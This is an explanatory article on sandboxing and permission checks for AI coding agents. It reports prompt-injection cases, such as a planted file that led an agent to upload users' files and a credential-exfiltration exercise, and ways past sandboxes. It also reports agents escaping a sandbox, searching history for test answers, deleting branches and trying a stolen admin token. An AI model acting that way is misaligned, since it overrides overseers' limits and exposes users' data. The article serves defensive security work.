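# Isolation and mediation as ways to confine AI agents' access to files, networks and credentials

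## What an AI agent can reach, and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web client. A program called the harness runs the model in a loop. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI work this way on developers' own machines, where they edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. With the access they need for this, they could also delete the wrong folder or send a secret to a stranger.

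Designers limit that access in two main ways. With isolation, they decide before the run what the agent's environment will contain, and the agent can act freely inside it. Mediation checks each request as the agent makes it. Many 2026 designs combine the two.

### From tool call to system call

A language model on its own only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text becomes an action in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and its relatives; coding agents work the same way. The harness sends the model a list of messages containing the tool descriptions, the user's request and notes from earlier sessions. The model returns a structured response, from which the harness extracts a tool name and arguments. The harness then runs the tool, appends the output to the list and calls the model again. This loop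 repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

Most of what matters for security happens when the harness runs the tool. Suppose the tool is a shell and the argument is a command that starts a test suite. The harness requests a new process from the operating system, the shell in that process starts the test program, and the test program opens files and network connections. Each of these actions requires a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the disk, the network card and the table of running processes. One tool call can set off thousands of system calls, most of which neither the model nor the harness specified. The kernel receives an operation, a path or an address, and the identity of the process making the request, but not the prompt or the reason for the request.

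On an ordinary machine that identity is the user's account. A process normally inherits the account of the process that started it, so when a developer launches an agent, the harness runs as the developer, and so does every shell, test program and install script beneath it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call such authority ambient because a program uses it without selecting it. Their example is the Unix function that opens a file. The caller supplies a path but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on who the caller is.

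An access control list records who may use a file. Operating systems write these lists in terms of user accounts because the set of users is stable, while processes start and stop constantly. The resulting control is coarse, since by default the kernel gives all of an account's processes the same access. An agent running under a developer's account can therefore reach the same files as the developer's text editor, even if the agent has just read a hostile web page.

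In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent has no lower level of privilege for handling untrusted material. They describe it as running "in effect at ring 0", the processor mode of the kernel, though this isn't literally true because an ordinary user's authority stops well short of the kernel's. The model reads the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, and any action it then chooses runs with the developer's full authority. This applies to any agent that runs without a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code.

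### One task and its resources

Suppose a developer gives an agent an ordinary job, fixing a bug in a repository. The agent must find and edit the faulty code, install a package that the fix depends on, run the tests, and push a branch (upload its changes to a git host where colleagues can review them). The repository also contains a configuration file with the production database password. The job doesn't require that password, because the tests use a small local database.

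| Resource | What the task needs | What the agent could reach with the developer's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The repository folder (the workspace) without the password file; the language's compiler or interpreter and libraries; a temporary folder; the package cache | The password file; every other project; documents, mail and browser data; shell start-up files; the harness's own settings |
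| Network | The package registry; the git host; the local test database; for the harness, the model provider | Any internet address; the company's internal services, including the production database; other programs listening on the machine |
| Secrets | The use of one credential, to push one branch | The text of that credential and everything else it permits; cloud keys, login keys for other machines, browser sessions |
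| Processes | A shell, git, the package installer, the test runner | Any program already installed or newly downloaded; background jobs that outlive the session; the developer's other programs, which it could stop; all the machine's processor time and memory |

Two of these entries are hard for any design to handle. The password file is inside the folder the agent has to work on, so confining the agent to that folder still lets it read the password. The push needs a credential, which on many machines is a file that any process run by the developer can read. The package adds a further difficulty, because strangers wrote its install script and its code, and both run with the same authority as everything else.

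### Three sources of harm

*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, which makes such agents, sorts the risks by whether the harm begins with the user, the model or an outside attacker. All three kinds of risk can arise during the bug fix.

A careless user might tell the agent to skip review and push straight to the main branch, or approve a clean-up command without understanding what it deletes. A malicious user might directly ask the agent to cause damage.

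A model can also misbehave without being attacked or told to. For example, if a test fails because the local database lacks a table, an agent might find the production password and run the test on the production database instead. Anthropic reports that its own models have similarly escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, though it does not say how often. It argues that a stronger model makes fewer plain errors but finds more ways around unwritten restrictions.

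The outside attacker may attack the harness or its proxies by conventional means, or may use prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. For example, a line in the new package's documentation could tell the agent to include the configuration file in the branch. The agent then acts as a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of a party that has none. Li and colleagues class this as a new form of an old attack, in which untrusted input hijacks a program's control flow. Vetting the tools does not prevent it because, as Anthropic points out, a connector to a code host can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned document into the model's context.

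The sources can also overlap. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, in an internal exercise, emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the employee ran it. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude Code did in 24 of 25 attempts. This was one prompt in one exercise, so the figure is not a general success rate. Better training may still not prevent such attacks, because the attacker's instruction arrived as the user's own, and comparing the agent's conduct with the user's wishes would not reveal the attack.

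Who is at fault matters a good deal when choosing a design. A check that asks the user for approval gives some protection against the model and outsiders, but almost none against the user. A boundary that keeps credentials out of the environment gives the same protection against all three.

### Isolation and mediation defined

Under isolation, the designer fixes a set R of resources before the run. The agent's request to perform action *a* on resource *o* succeeds exactly when *o* is in R, whatever *a* is. In most implementations, excluded resources have no name inside the environment, so a request for one fails in the same way as a request for a file that doesn't exist.

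Real systems make slightly finer distinctions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The definition still holds if R contains a read-only view of the folder instead of the folder itself.

For the bug fix, R might include a copy of the repository with the password file removed, the language's tools, a route to the package registry, and the git host and a credential for it. If that credential also works on the main branch, the agent can push there.

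Mediation computes a decision *d* for each request when the agent makes it:

*d* = *f*(*s*, *a*, *o*, *c*), where *d* is allow, ask or deny.

Here *s* is the requester, *a* the action, *o* the object and *c* the context, such as the time of day, the task the user set, or what the agent has read so far. The function *f* is the policy. "Ask" holds the request until a person, or in some products a second model, approves or denies it. A policy for the bug fix could allow edits in the workspace, deny reads of the password file, ask before any package installation, and allow pushes to new branches only. The rule about branches has no counterpart in R, because it distinguishes between two actions on the same git host. But *f* must be correct for every request, and evaluating it requires knowing what the request will actually do.

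### Where the line blurs

Written this way, isolation is a special case of mediation in which the policy decides only by looking up the object in R, without requesting approval. It ignores the requester, the action and the context. The two are also similar in practice, because something has to enforce R by checking accesses while the agent runs.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) builds its first example of complete isolation from a check on every memory reference. Several programs share one machine, each running as if it had the machine to itself. A hardware register holds the address where the current program's memory begins and the length of that memory, and a circuit compares every memory reference with these two numbers. Only a supervisor program may load the register. Together, these restrictions give each program its own isolated virtual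 machine. Today's kernels and hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines) likewise check accesses to memory, files and devices.

The useful difference between isolation and mediation is when access is decided and in what terms. Under isolation, the designer decides once which memory ranges, mounted folders and network interfaces the agent can use, and the machine then only checks each access against those limits. Under mediation, the decision is made when a request arrives, in terms closer to the task, such as the command, branch or recipient. Comparing an address with a limit leaves very little room for misunderstanding, but it can't take the purpose of the access into account. A mediation rule such as "push to a new branch" can express a purpose, but a program then has to work out from a line of shell whether that is all the line will do.

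A domain allowlist, which permits connections only to listed network destinations, has features of both isolation and mediation. It resembles isolation because the designer writes it before the run and it does not distinguish between actions, but it is closer to mediation in that a proxy checks each connection against a list of named services. Anthropic changed its view of allowlists after an outside researcher's report about Claude Cowork. The product needed access to Anthropic's API to work, so the API had to be on the allowlist. A file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, which the agent used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a listed destination.

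Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as a grant of every function the domain offers, which is what membership of R means. The repair used mediation. A new proxy passes requests to that interface only if they carry the session token of the user's own environment. The bug-fixing task has the same weakness, because a git host on the allowlist accepts uploads to every account it serves, not only the developer's.

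### The older statements of the problem

Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence at the time was to keep outsiders away from the machine, but this didn't stop a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An agent influenced by an injected instruction is in much the same position as that user.

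Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with subjects in the rows, objects in the columns and permitted operations in the cells. This matrix is the function *f* without context or the option to ask. The mechanism must meet three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson applied them to a Honeywell system of the day. Its hardware confined user programs to their own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

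Li and colleagues apply Anderson's three requirements to agents. They find that rules written into the prompt fail all three, and that checks inside individual tools fail the requirement that every access be checked. In their experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell. The experiments tested whether a boundary holds at all, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. They do show that mediating access is not enough to make a reference monitor. A register that bounds memory comes close to meeting Anderson's requirements, but an approval dialog attached to one tool does not.

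Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, started from a different worry. A customer hands data to a program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure that the program will not pass the data to its owner. Access control cannot settle this, because the program needs the data to do its work. Lampson's first rule is total isolation: a confined program calls no other program. The rule suffices, and he dismissed it at once as "quite impractical", since even innocent-looking calls to the operating system can leak. He then sorted the leaks by channel:

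- Storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- Legitimate channels, which the program needs for its business. His example is the bill for the service, which can encode a few bits of the customer's data.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. A program can vary its load on the machine, and another program can time the effect.

Lampson thought an operating system could close the storage channels by fairly straightforward means once someone had identified them all. For the other channels, he proposed that the customer, not the program, should determine what goes into them, or that the customer should settle for limiting their capacity. In the bug-fix example, the pushed branch corresponds to Lampson's bill, since it has to leave the environment and its commits can contain a password as well as the fix. Lampson also noted that a leak generally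 leaves no trace. Anthropic similarly observes that after a successful injection against an agent, the log shows an ordinary, authorised call.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned this experience into design principles, two of which recur in the debate over agents. Least privilege means that a program runs with only the permissions its job requires. The table above gives a rough idea of how far an agent with a developer's full authority falls short of this. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, explicitly including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. Claude Code did not meet this standard at start-up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a project's own settings took effect before the user had answered the prompt asking whether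 to trust the folder.

The same paper contrasts isolation with controlled sharing. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines complete isolation as separating users into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow, so each user might as well have a private computer. An agent that has to push a branch can't work under complete isolation. Controlled sharing, which sets who may do what with each item, needs far more machinery, and the hardest part is handling changes to permissions. A fixed set of permissions is fairly easy to state and build. If programs can change permissions while running, one must also ask whether a program may change the rule about a file, and who may change the rule that governs such changes. These questions arise for an agent that can edit its own harness's settings, but not for one with a fixed R.

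## The case for isolating the whole environment

Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* argues for isolation because nobody can list in advance the commands that an agent will run. Teleport argues that because a model's output varies from run to run, a designer has to assume that the agent may execute any code, and that the only truly secure protection is to keep the agent apart from the systems it could harm. Teleport sells hosted environments of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

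The bug fix needs only a copy of the repository, the language's tools, a package registry and a git host, but nobody could list every harmful thing that a shell can do with the developer's account. If the designer leaves the production password out of the environment, the agent can't use or leak it, whatever led it to try. The designer therefore doesn't have to foresee the test run on the production database, the instruction hidden in a package's documentation, or the prompt that the developer pasted in without reading.

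Rules about commands demand much more foresight. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has offered such rules for some time but concluded that they can't replace a sandbox. A rule against git commands does little to protect a repository's internal records, because an agent can reach the same files through a script or another programming language. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's red team (its in-house attackers) published in January 2026, explains that a harness can inspect a tool call before running it, but can't monitor or control any further program that the command starts. Restrictions in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

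Training the model to resist attacks helps, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic reports that in a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. An attacker can make many attempts against an agent that reads outside material all day.

Teleport adds that identity checks, permissions and logs all depend on isolation. If an agent can find a stray key on the disk, it can use it to contact a database directly, bypassing the system meant to check and record its requests.

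### When the attack comes through the user

Anthropic's clearest evidence for putting limits in the environment comes from an exercise in February 2026. Claude Code followed a prompt from a deceived employee and sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft. Egress controls would block the upload regardless of intent, and file boundaries would keep the credentials folder out of reach. Anthropic reports no runs with these limits in place, but the theft required both reading the file and uploading it, so either limit would have prevented it. The exercise is evidence against checks that judge intent, but weaker evidence against fixed rules, since a rule denying every process access to the credentials folder would also have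 worked.

When staff later discussed the working prompt on Slack, somebody pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. They added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### From namespaces to virtual machines

There are several ways to build a restricted environment. They differ mainly in how much of the operating system the agent's programs share with the rest of the machine, and therefore in how much software the designer has to trust.

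A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one part of the system, such as the file tree, the network interfaces or the process table. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them. The new file tree starts empty, so, as Zed explains, even a command that prints one word fails because the printing program is missing. The harness therefore specifies which real folders bubblewrap should mount, or attach to the new tree. It might mount the whole disk read-only and then the workspace with write access.

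Anthropic isolates Claude Code's sandboxed commands from the developer's network by running them in a network namespace with no connection to it. A relay connects the namespace to an outside proxy, which checks the name of each requested host against the permitted ones. Programs that can't use the proxy can't connect, even to a permitted host. Any process that a command starts runs in the same namespaces.

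The usual sandbox configuration limits what an agent can change and contact, but it protects secrets poorly because it leaves most files readable. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly the entire computer, including credential files, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide. Sandboxed terminal commands in Zed can also read most of the disk.

Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel, restricts what a process can access without changing the file tree. A process can apply Landlock to itself without administrator rights and can't undo the restriction while it runs, according to OpenParallax, an agent system that uses it this way. Child processes inherit the restriction. A forbidden file stays at its path, but the kernel refuses to let the process open it. Since Linux 6.7, Landlock can also restrict network connections.

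Seccomp filters system calls. The harness loads a fixed filter before the command starts, and the kernel applies it to that command and all its descendants. The filter can block the calls that open network connections, but it cannot easily check a file's path, so designers pair it with a separate mechanism for controlling file access. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock for this. OpenAI has since changed the Linux default to bubblewrap plus seccomp.

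The code editor Cursor still pairs Landlock with seccomp. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explains that users can protect secrets inside the workspace by listing files for Cursor to ignore. The sandbox lays an overlay file system over the real one and replaces the ignored files with locked copies in the overlay. A developer could list the repository's password file, for example, and the agent's commands would be unable to read it even though it hadn't moved. Finding and replacing these files is the slowest part of the Linux sandbox.

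On macOS, Cursor uses Seatbelt, in which the kernel enforces a profile that restricts a command and all its descendant processes. The profile can permit or deny system calls, as well as reads and writes to particular files. Cursor generates a fresh profile from the user, workspace and administrator settings. Apple deprecated Seatbelt's command-line tool in 2016, but Haugland found the alternatives worse. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers would have allowed only Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

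Seatbelt checks each access as it happens, so a rule can cover files that don't exist yet. Anthropic notes the resulting difference between macOS and Linux in its sandbox runtime, a package that can enclose any program, including all of Claude Code. On macOS, the runtime's ban on changing sensitive project files also covers repositories the agent creates during the session, but on Linux the runtime fixes the list of protected files at launch and misses later ones. The Seatbelt profile blocks every network connection except the one to the proxy. The agent can still read secrets unless the profile specifically blocks access to them.

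With all the mechanisms above, the agent's programs still use the host's kernel. **gVisor** puts a second kernel in between, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. The agent's processes, their child processes and the files they see are all inside this substitute system. Host files, network routes and secrets enter it only if the operator supplies them. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but says its guarantees may be weaker than those of a virtual machine.

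A virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware, and a microVM is a small version that starts quickly. Docker's *Isolation layers* documents a product that gives each agent a microVM. The agent can become administrator inside it, because the product relies on the hypervisor for protection. Processes in one microVM can't see those on the host or in another microVM, and outbound connections pass through a proxy on the host. Each microVM also has its own Docker engine, so the agent can build and start containers without access to the host's engine.

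The product keeps the values of model-provider keys outside the machine, and the proxy adds them to outgoing requests. It deliberately leaves some openings. By default, for example, a process inside can use the developer's login-key program to authenticate, although it can't read the key. Docker also warns that a sandboxed process can place text on the host's clipboard, which the developer might paste.

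### Anthropic's three patterns

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it had matched these mechanisms to three products. The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Because the code never runs on the user's machine, Anthropic is left with the usual work of a cloud provider, which is to protect its infrastructure and keep customers isolated from each other. But the agent has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

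Those limits don't suit Claude Code, because developers want it to work on local projects. At launch it read freely but asked before each write, shell command or network access. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as requests piled up. The company then added the bubblewrap and Seatbelt sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, though that figure measures interruptions, not attacks. The same article argues that both files and the network must be limited, because a hijacked agent could send out login keys if only files were limited, and could tamper its way out of the sandbox and regain the network if only the network were limited.

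Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't read a shell command and so couldn't judge a request to run one. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that applied at all times without depending on the user. It put Cowork in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. The machine contains the workspace the user selected and a folder of Claude's settings. Credentials stay in the host's keychain.

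At first, Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the machine, which Anthropic saw as a security advantage. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. Cowork had no outside process that could grant such an exception.

Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine made Cowork fragile, however, because any startup failure left the user with no agent. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond when the machine is down and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach. But the loop now handles the model's output outside the virtual machine, which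 can no longer confine the effects of a flaw in the loop.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools, onto the host. Some of them had to work with databases and other programs there anyway, and Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's red team calls three controls mandatory, based on attacks it has seen work. The first blocks network connections except to known-good destinations, which makes it harder for an attacker to steal data or control the machine remotely. The second blocks writes outside the workspace, because the system runs some files there automatically, such as shell start-up scripts. The third blocks all writes to the agent's own configuration files, even inside the workspace, because they can contain hooks, which are commands that the harness runs on certain events,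 often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA doesn't let the user approve exceptions to this third control, so anyone who wants to change such a file has to edit it by hand.

Six further controls are recommendations:

- Block reads outside the workspace, apart from what the sandbox needs to start.
- Sandbox the whole editor and everything it launches, not only the shell.
- Use virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.
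- Ask for fresh approval every time an action would break the isolation rules, and never store an approval for reuse.
- Start with few or no secrets and supply only those the task needs, preferably through a broker that issues short-lived ones.
- Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly, so that old code and credentials don't pile up in it.

The list relies mostly on isolation but keeps some mediation. An organisation sets bans that no user can override, the agent works freely in the workspace, a few named exceptions cover special needs, and a person decides everything else. NVIDIA wants people to have to make such decisions only rarely.

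The team's later findings support the emphasis on keeping secrets out of the environment. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reviews six months of the team's attacks on agents, mostly chat-based ones. Tight egress controls forced the team to work entirely through the agent, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. The team still often obtained credentials by coaxing the agent into revealing them in the chat, which had to stay open for the agent to be useful, much like the bill in Lampson's example. The post gives no success rates, and NVIDIA offers its own sandbox.

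### Which agents start out isolated

The makers' documentation in autumn 2026 gives a mixed picture of what a user gets without changing any settings.

| Product | Isolated by default? | What the boundary covers | Where the agent's code can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | No | Once on: shell commands and the processes they start | Workspace and a temporary folder | No domain at first; new ones need a decision |
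| Codex on the user's machine | Yes | File edits, commands and the processes they start | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected paths | Off |
| Codex cloud | Yes | The whole environment, a container at OpenAI | Inside the container | Off while the agent works |
| Zed | Yes, since release 1.14 | The terminal and web-fetching tools | Project folders, except git's records | Off until the user grants it |
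| Claude Cowork | Yes | Code execution, but not the loop or local MCP servers | The virtual machine and folders mounted for writing | Listed destinations |

OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex applies the sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. Claude Code users have to switch the sandbox on, and if a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. A command that fails in the sandbox may also be retried outside it, usually after the user or a classifier has approved it. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. Haugland reported in February 2026 that a third of Cursor's requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

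Even when the sandbox is on, it may not enclose the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in file and web tools run outside it and follow separate permission rules, while command hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic therefore says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs, and tells users who disable all approval requests to run the entire program in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who build their own agents to use isolated computers such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data.

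The local sandboxes come fairly close to meeting NVIDIA's three mandatory controls for the commands they cover. They mostly leave out the ban NVIDIA recommends on reading the rest of the disk, so the strongest argument for isolation only partly applies to them.

### Damage to what is inside

An isolated agent can still ruin whatever its environment contains. If the developer mounts the real project folder with write access, the agent can delete it or leave something in it that does harm later. Docker warns that a mounted project holds files that run during ordinary work: git hooks when the developer commits, build files when the developer compiles, and editor tasks when the project opens. These files run on the host with the developer's full permissions.

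Agent makers protect the most obvious of these files. Claude Code's sandbox denies writes to git hooks, shell start-up files and its own settings, and a user's permission rule can't override this. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists similar read-only paths for Codex, and Zed doesn't let its agent even request write access to git's records. But such lists can't include the source code, because the agent has to change it to fix the bug. The developer's next build will then run the changed code.

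A disposable copy deals with the first half of the problem. In Docker's clone mode, the sandbox mounts the repository read-only and makes a private clone inside the microVM. The agent edits the clone, so the original doesn't change. When the agent finishes, the developer fetches its commits as they would from an untrusted remote repository, and nothing enters the project until the developer merges it. If the result is bad, the developer deletes the sandbox.

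Clone mode stops the agent from changing the original but not from reading it. The read-only mount includes files that git doesn't track, so the agent in the bug-fix example could still read the production password. Docker advises keeping secrets outside the folder. It also offers a mode with no host workspace, in which the agent starts in the sandbox's own file system.

Snapshots are a simpler safeguard for people who let the agent work on the original files. A snapshot records the state of the files so that the user can restore it later. A git commit does this for tracked code, and OpenAI advises users to commit often and start from a clean state. Untracked files need a separate backup. Restoring a snapshot repairs the files, but it can't take back data that has already been sent out or undo a change to an outside database.

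Whichever copy the agent works on, someone has to review its changes when they leave the environment. OpenAI recommends exporting them as a patch, a file that lists only the differences, and reviewing it like a colleague's proposal. Docker suggests treating the changes with the suspicion you would give an untrusted contributor's. It notes that changed git hooks don't appear in the usual list of differences, so users of a direct mount have to check for them separately.

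Review at the end is a form of mediation, and reviewers can miss things. But the developer judges one finished set of changes, in a language they read every day, instead of interpreting dozens of intermediate commands while the agent waits. Most teams already review code before merging it.

### What an isolated agent can get done

The other common objection is that an agent cut off from everything can't do much. Anthropic accepts this about claude.ai, where the potential for harm is small but usefulness is also limited. The bug fix seems to support the objection, because it needs a package from the internet and ends with a push to a git host.

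One way to avoid the first need is to do the network work before the agent starts. OpenAI runs Codex cloud in two phases. During set-up, the environment has network access and any secrets the user has configured, and it installs the dependencies. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and by default the agent works offline. This suits the bug fix if the developer knows in advance which package it needs. If the agent discovers the need halfway through, it can't download the package. Set-up is also risky, because a malicious package's install script would run during the only phase with access to both the secrets and the network.

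Inside a strong boundary, an agent can have more freedom than anyone would allow it on the developer's own system. It can become administrator, install any software, start containers and destroy the test database. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop for approval 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This figure comes from Cursor's maker, and Haugland doesn't explain how the two groups were matched.

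Some of the lost ability also came from not explaining the restrictions to agents. In early tests at Cursor, agents kept retrying blocked commands unchanged. Once the harness showed them which restriction had caused the failure, and sometimes advised asking for more access, Haugland's team found that agents recovered much better and did significantly better on its internal benchmark.

If the agent works in a disposable clone, the developer can fetch the branch, review it and push it with a credential that never entered the sandbox. The agent still does most of the work, but a person performs the one step that affects others. This works for tasks whose output a person can inspect before it is used, such as code, a report or a data analysis. It doesn't work for an agent that has to answer customers overnight or restart a failing server, because those tasks consist of actions on outside systems.

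## The case for checking each request

An agent that restarts failing servers needs access to them, and the same access often lets it shut them down or wipe them. A rule that allows restarts and refuses deletions helps prevent this, but a stronger virtual machine around the agent doesn't, because harmful commands leave it by the same route as useful ones. Supporters of mediation argue that most of the harm agents do comes from misusing access they were given.

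Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from an internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a production database. No attacker was involved, and in each case the model was trying to be helpful. Isolation would have prevented the database incident if the environment had contained no database credential. The deleted branches are a better argument for mediation, because a credential that can push a branch can usually delete one too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also concludes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task.

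Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that because an agent decides what to run as it goes, rules fixed beforehand have to allow whatever any step might need. In the bug fix, installing the package requires the network but running the tests doesn't. One fixed set of rules for both steps would give the tests, and the strangers' code in them, network access they don't need. Wang and Zheng conclude that the agent needs rules that can change during the run, whereas Teleport argues from the same unpredictability that the agent needs to be isolated. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, which develops the sandbox the paper describes.

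### Where a check can sit

A system can check a request at several points between the model's choice of an action and the action's effect. Different information about the request is available at each point.

| Place of the check | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and hooks in the harness | The tool, its arguments and, if needed, the conversation | What a program does after the harness starts it |
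| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Each call to a connected tool | Shell commands, and what the tool really does with the call |
| The system-call boundary | Files opened, programs started and connections made by any process in the sandbox | What the user asked for, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| A broker outside the agent's environment | A request in the terms of the task, such as "push this branch" | Anything the agent can do without the broker |

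Harness rules are the easiest to write. In Claude Code they can specify tools, commands, paths and domains, and a hook can run the user's own test before a tool call. But the built-in rules can't express many of the restrictions people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in projects' instruction files for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that built-in controls could cover 16.6% of them, and human labels supported a lower figure. A permission pattern can block a path or a command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what the files contain. The bug fix needs this rule rather than a block on all commits, since the agent has to be able to commit something.

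Users also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered a general interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

It is difficult for a tool gateway to determine what each tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a gateway that sits between an agent and an MCP server. A model uses each tool's name, description and input format to label it with consequences such as spending, sending or deleting, and the gateway applies the user's rule for each consequence. When Yan simulated rules that forbade one kind of action, the gateway failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.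 The test included no deliberately misleading descriptions, and Yan doesn't consider the labelling reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

A check in front of the service can apply a rule no matter which credential the agent presents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on simulated services, in some runs with a gate that refused destructive requests. One agent tried to purge a calendar and reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused seven attempts, and none reached the service. A service that checked only credentials would presumably have accepted the token.

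### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock, a Linux sandbox for the commands an agent runs, combines isolation with mediation and needs no administrator rights. Wang and Zheng's principle is to enforce each restriction at the earliest point where a sound decision is possible.

The kernel enforces any rule the developer can set before the command starts. Landlock limits which folders the command can read or write, which TCP ports it can connect to and which outside processes it can communicate with. Seccomp blocks a fixed list of system calls. Sandlock installs both in a new process, which runs none of the agent's code until a supervisor is ready.

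The supervisor runs outside the sandbox, in the process that launched the command. It handles decisions that depend on a value in a system call, such as the address of a particular host. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor, which can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out itself. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to connect, so the program can't swap the address between the check and the connection. Such swaps were a known hazard for earlier system-call monitors. If Sandlock can't make a check safely, it refuses the call.

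An address reveals little about what a program does there, so Sandlock can also apply rules to web requests. The supervisor redirects the connection to a local proxy, which reads the request's method, host and path before forwarding it. For the bug fix, a developer could allow downloads from the package registry and refuse uploads to it. However, most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy can read it only if the program trusts the sandbox's certificate. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only where the connection goes.

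When one program starts another, the developer's code can inspect the new program's arguments. The kernel reads these arguments again after the supervisor approves the call, so Sandlock first freezes every process that could alter them. Wang and Zheng use this inspection to detect when the work enters a new phase. In the bug fix, the start of the test runner could be the signal to withdraw network access for the rest of the run. They don't treat the inspection as a boundary, because hostile code can rename a forbidden program or include its own version. A program that avoided the signal would keep its existing access but gain none.

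Sandlock can also undo changes to files. The supervisor redirects writes to a separate folder, and programs in the sandbox see the original files with the changes laid over them. When the command ends, the developer can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. Sandlock can't undo anything sent over the network. Wang and Zheng propose holding outgoing web requests until the developer accepts the result, but leave this for future work.

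In tests on a workstation, Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a trivial command, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. A throughput test sent 100,000 requests from 50 clients to the database Redis. Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the variation between runs. In Docker, throughput was about 76% of the unsandboxed rate.

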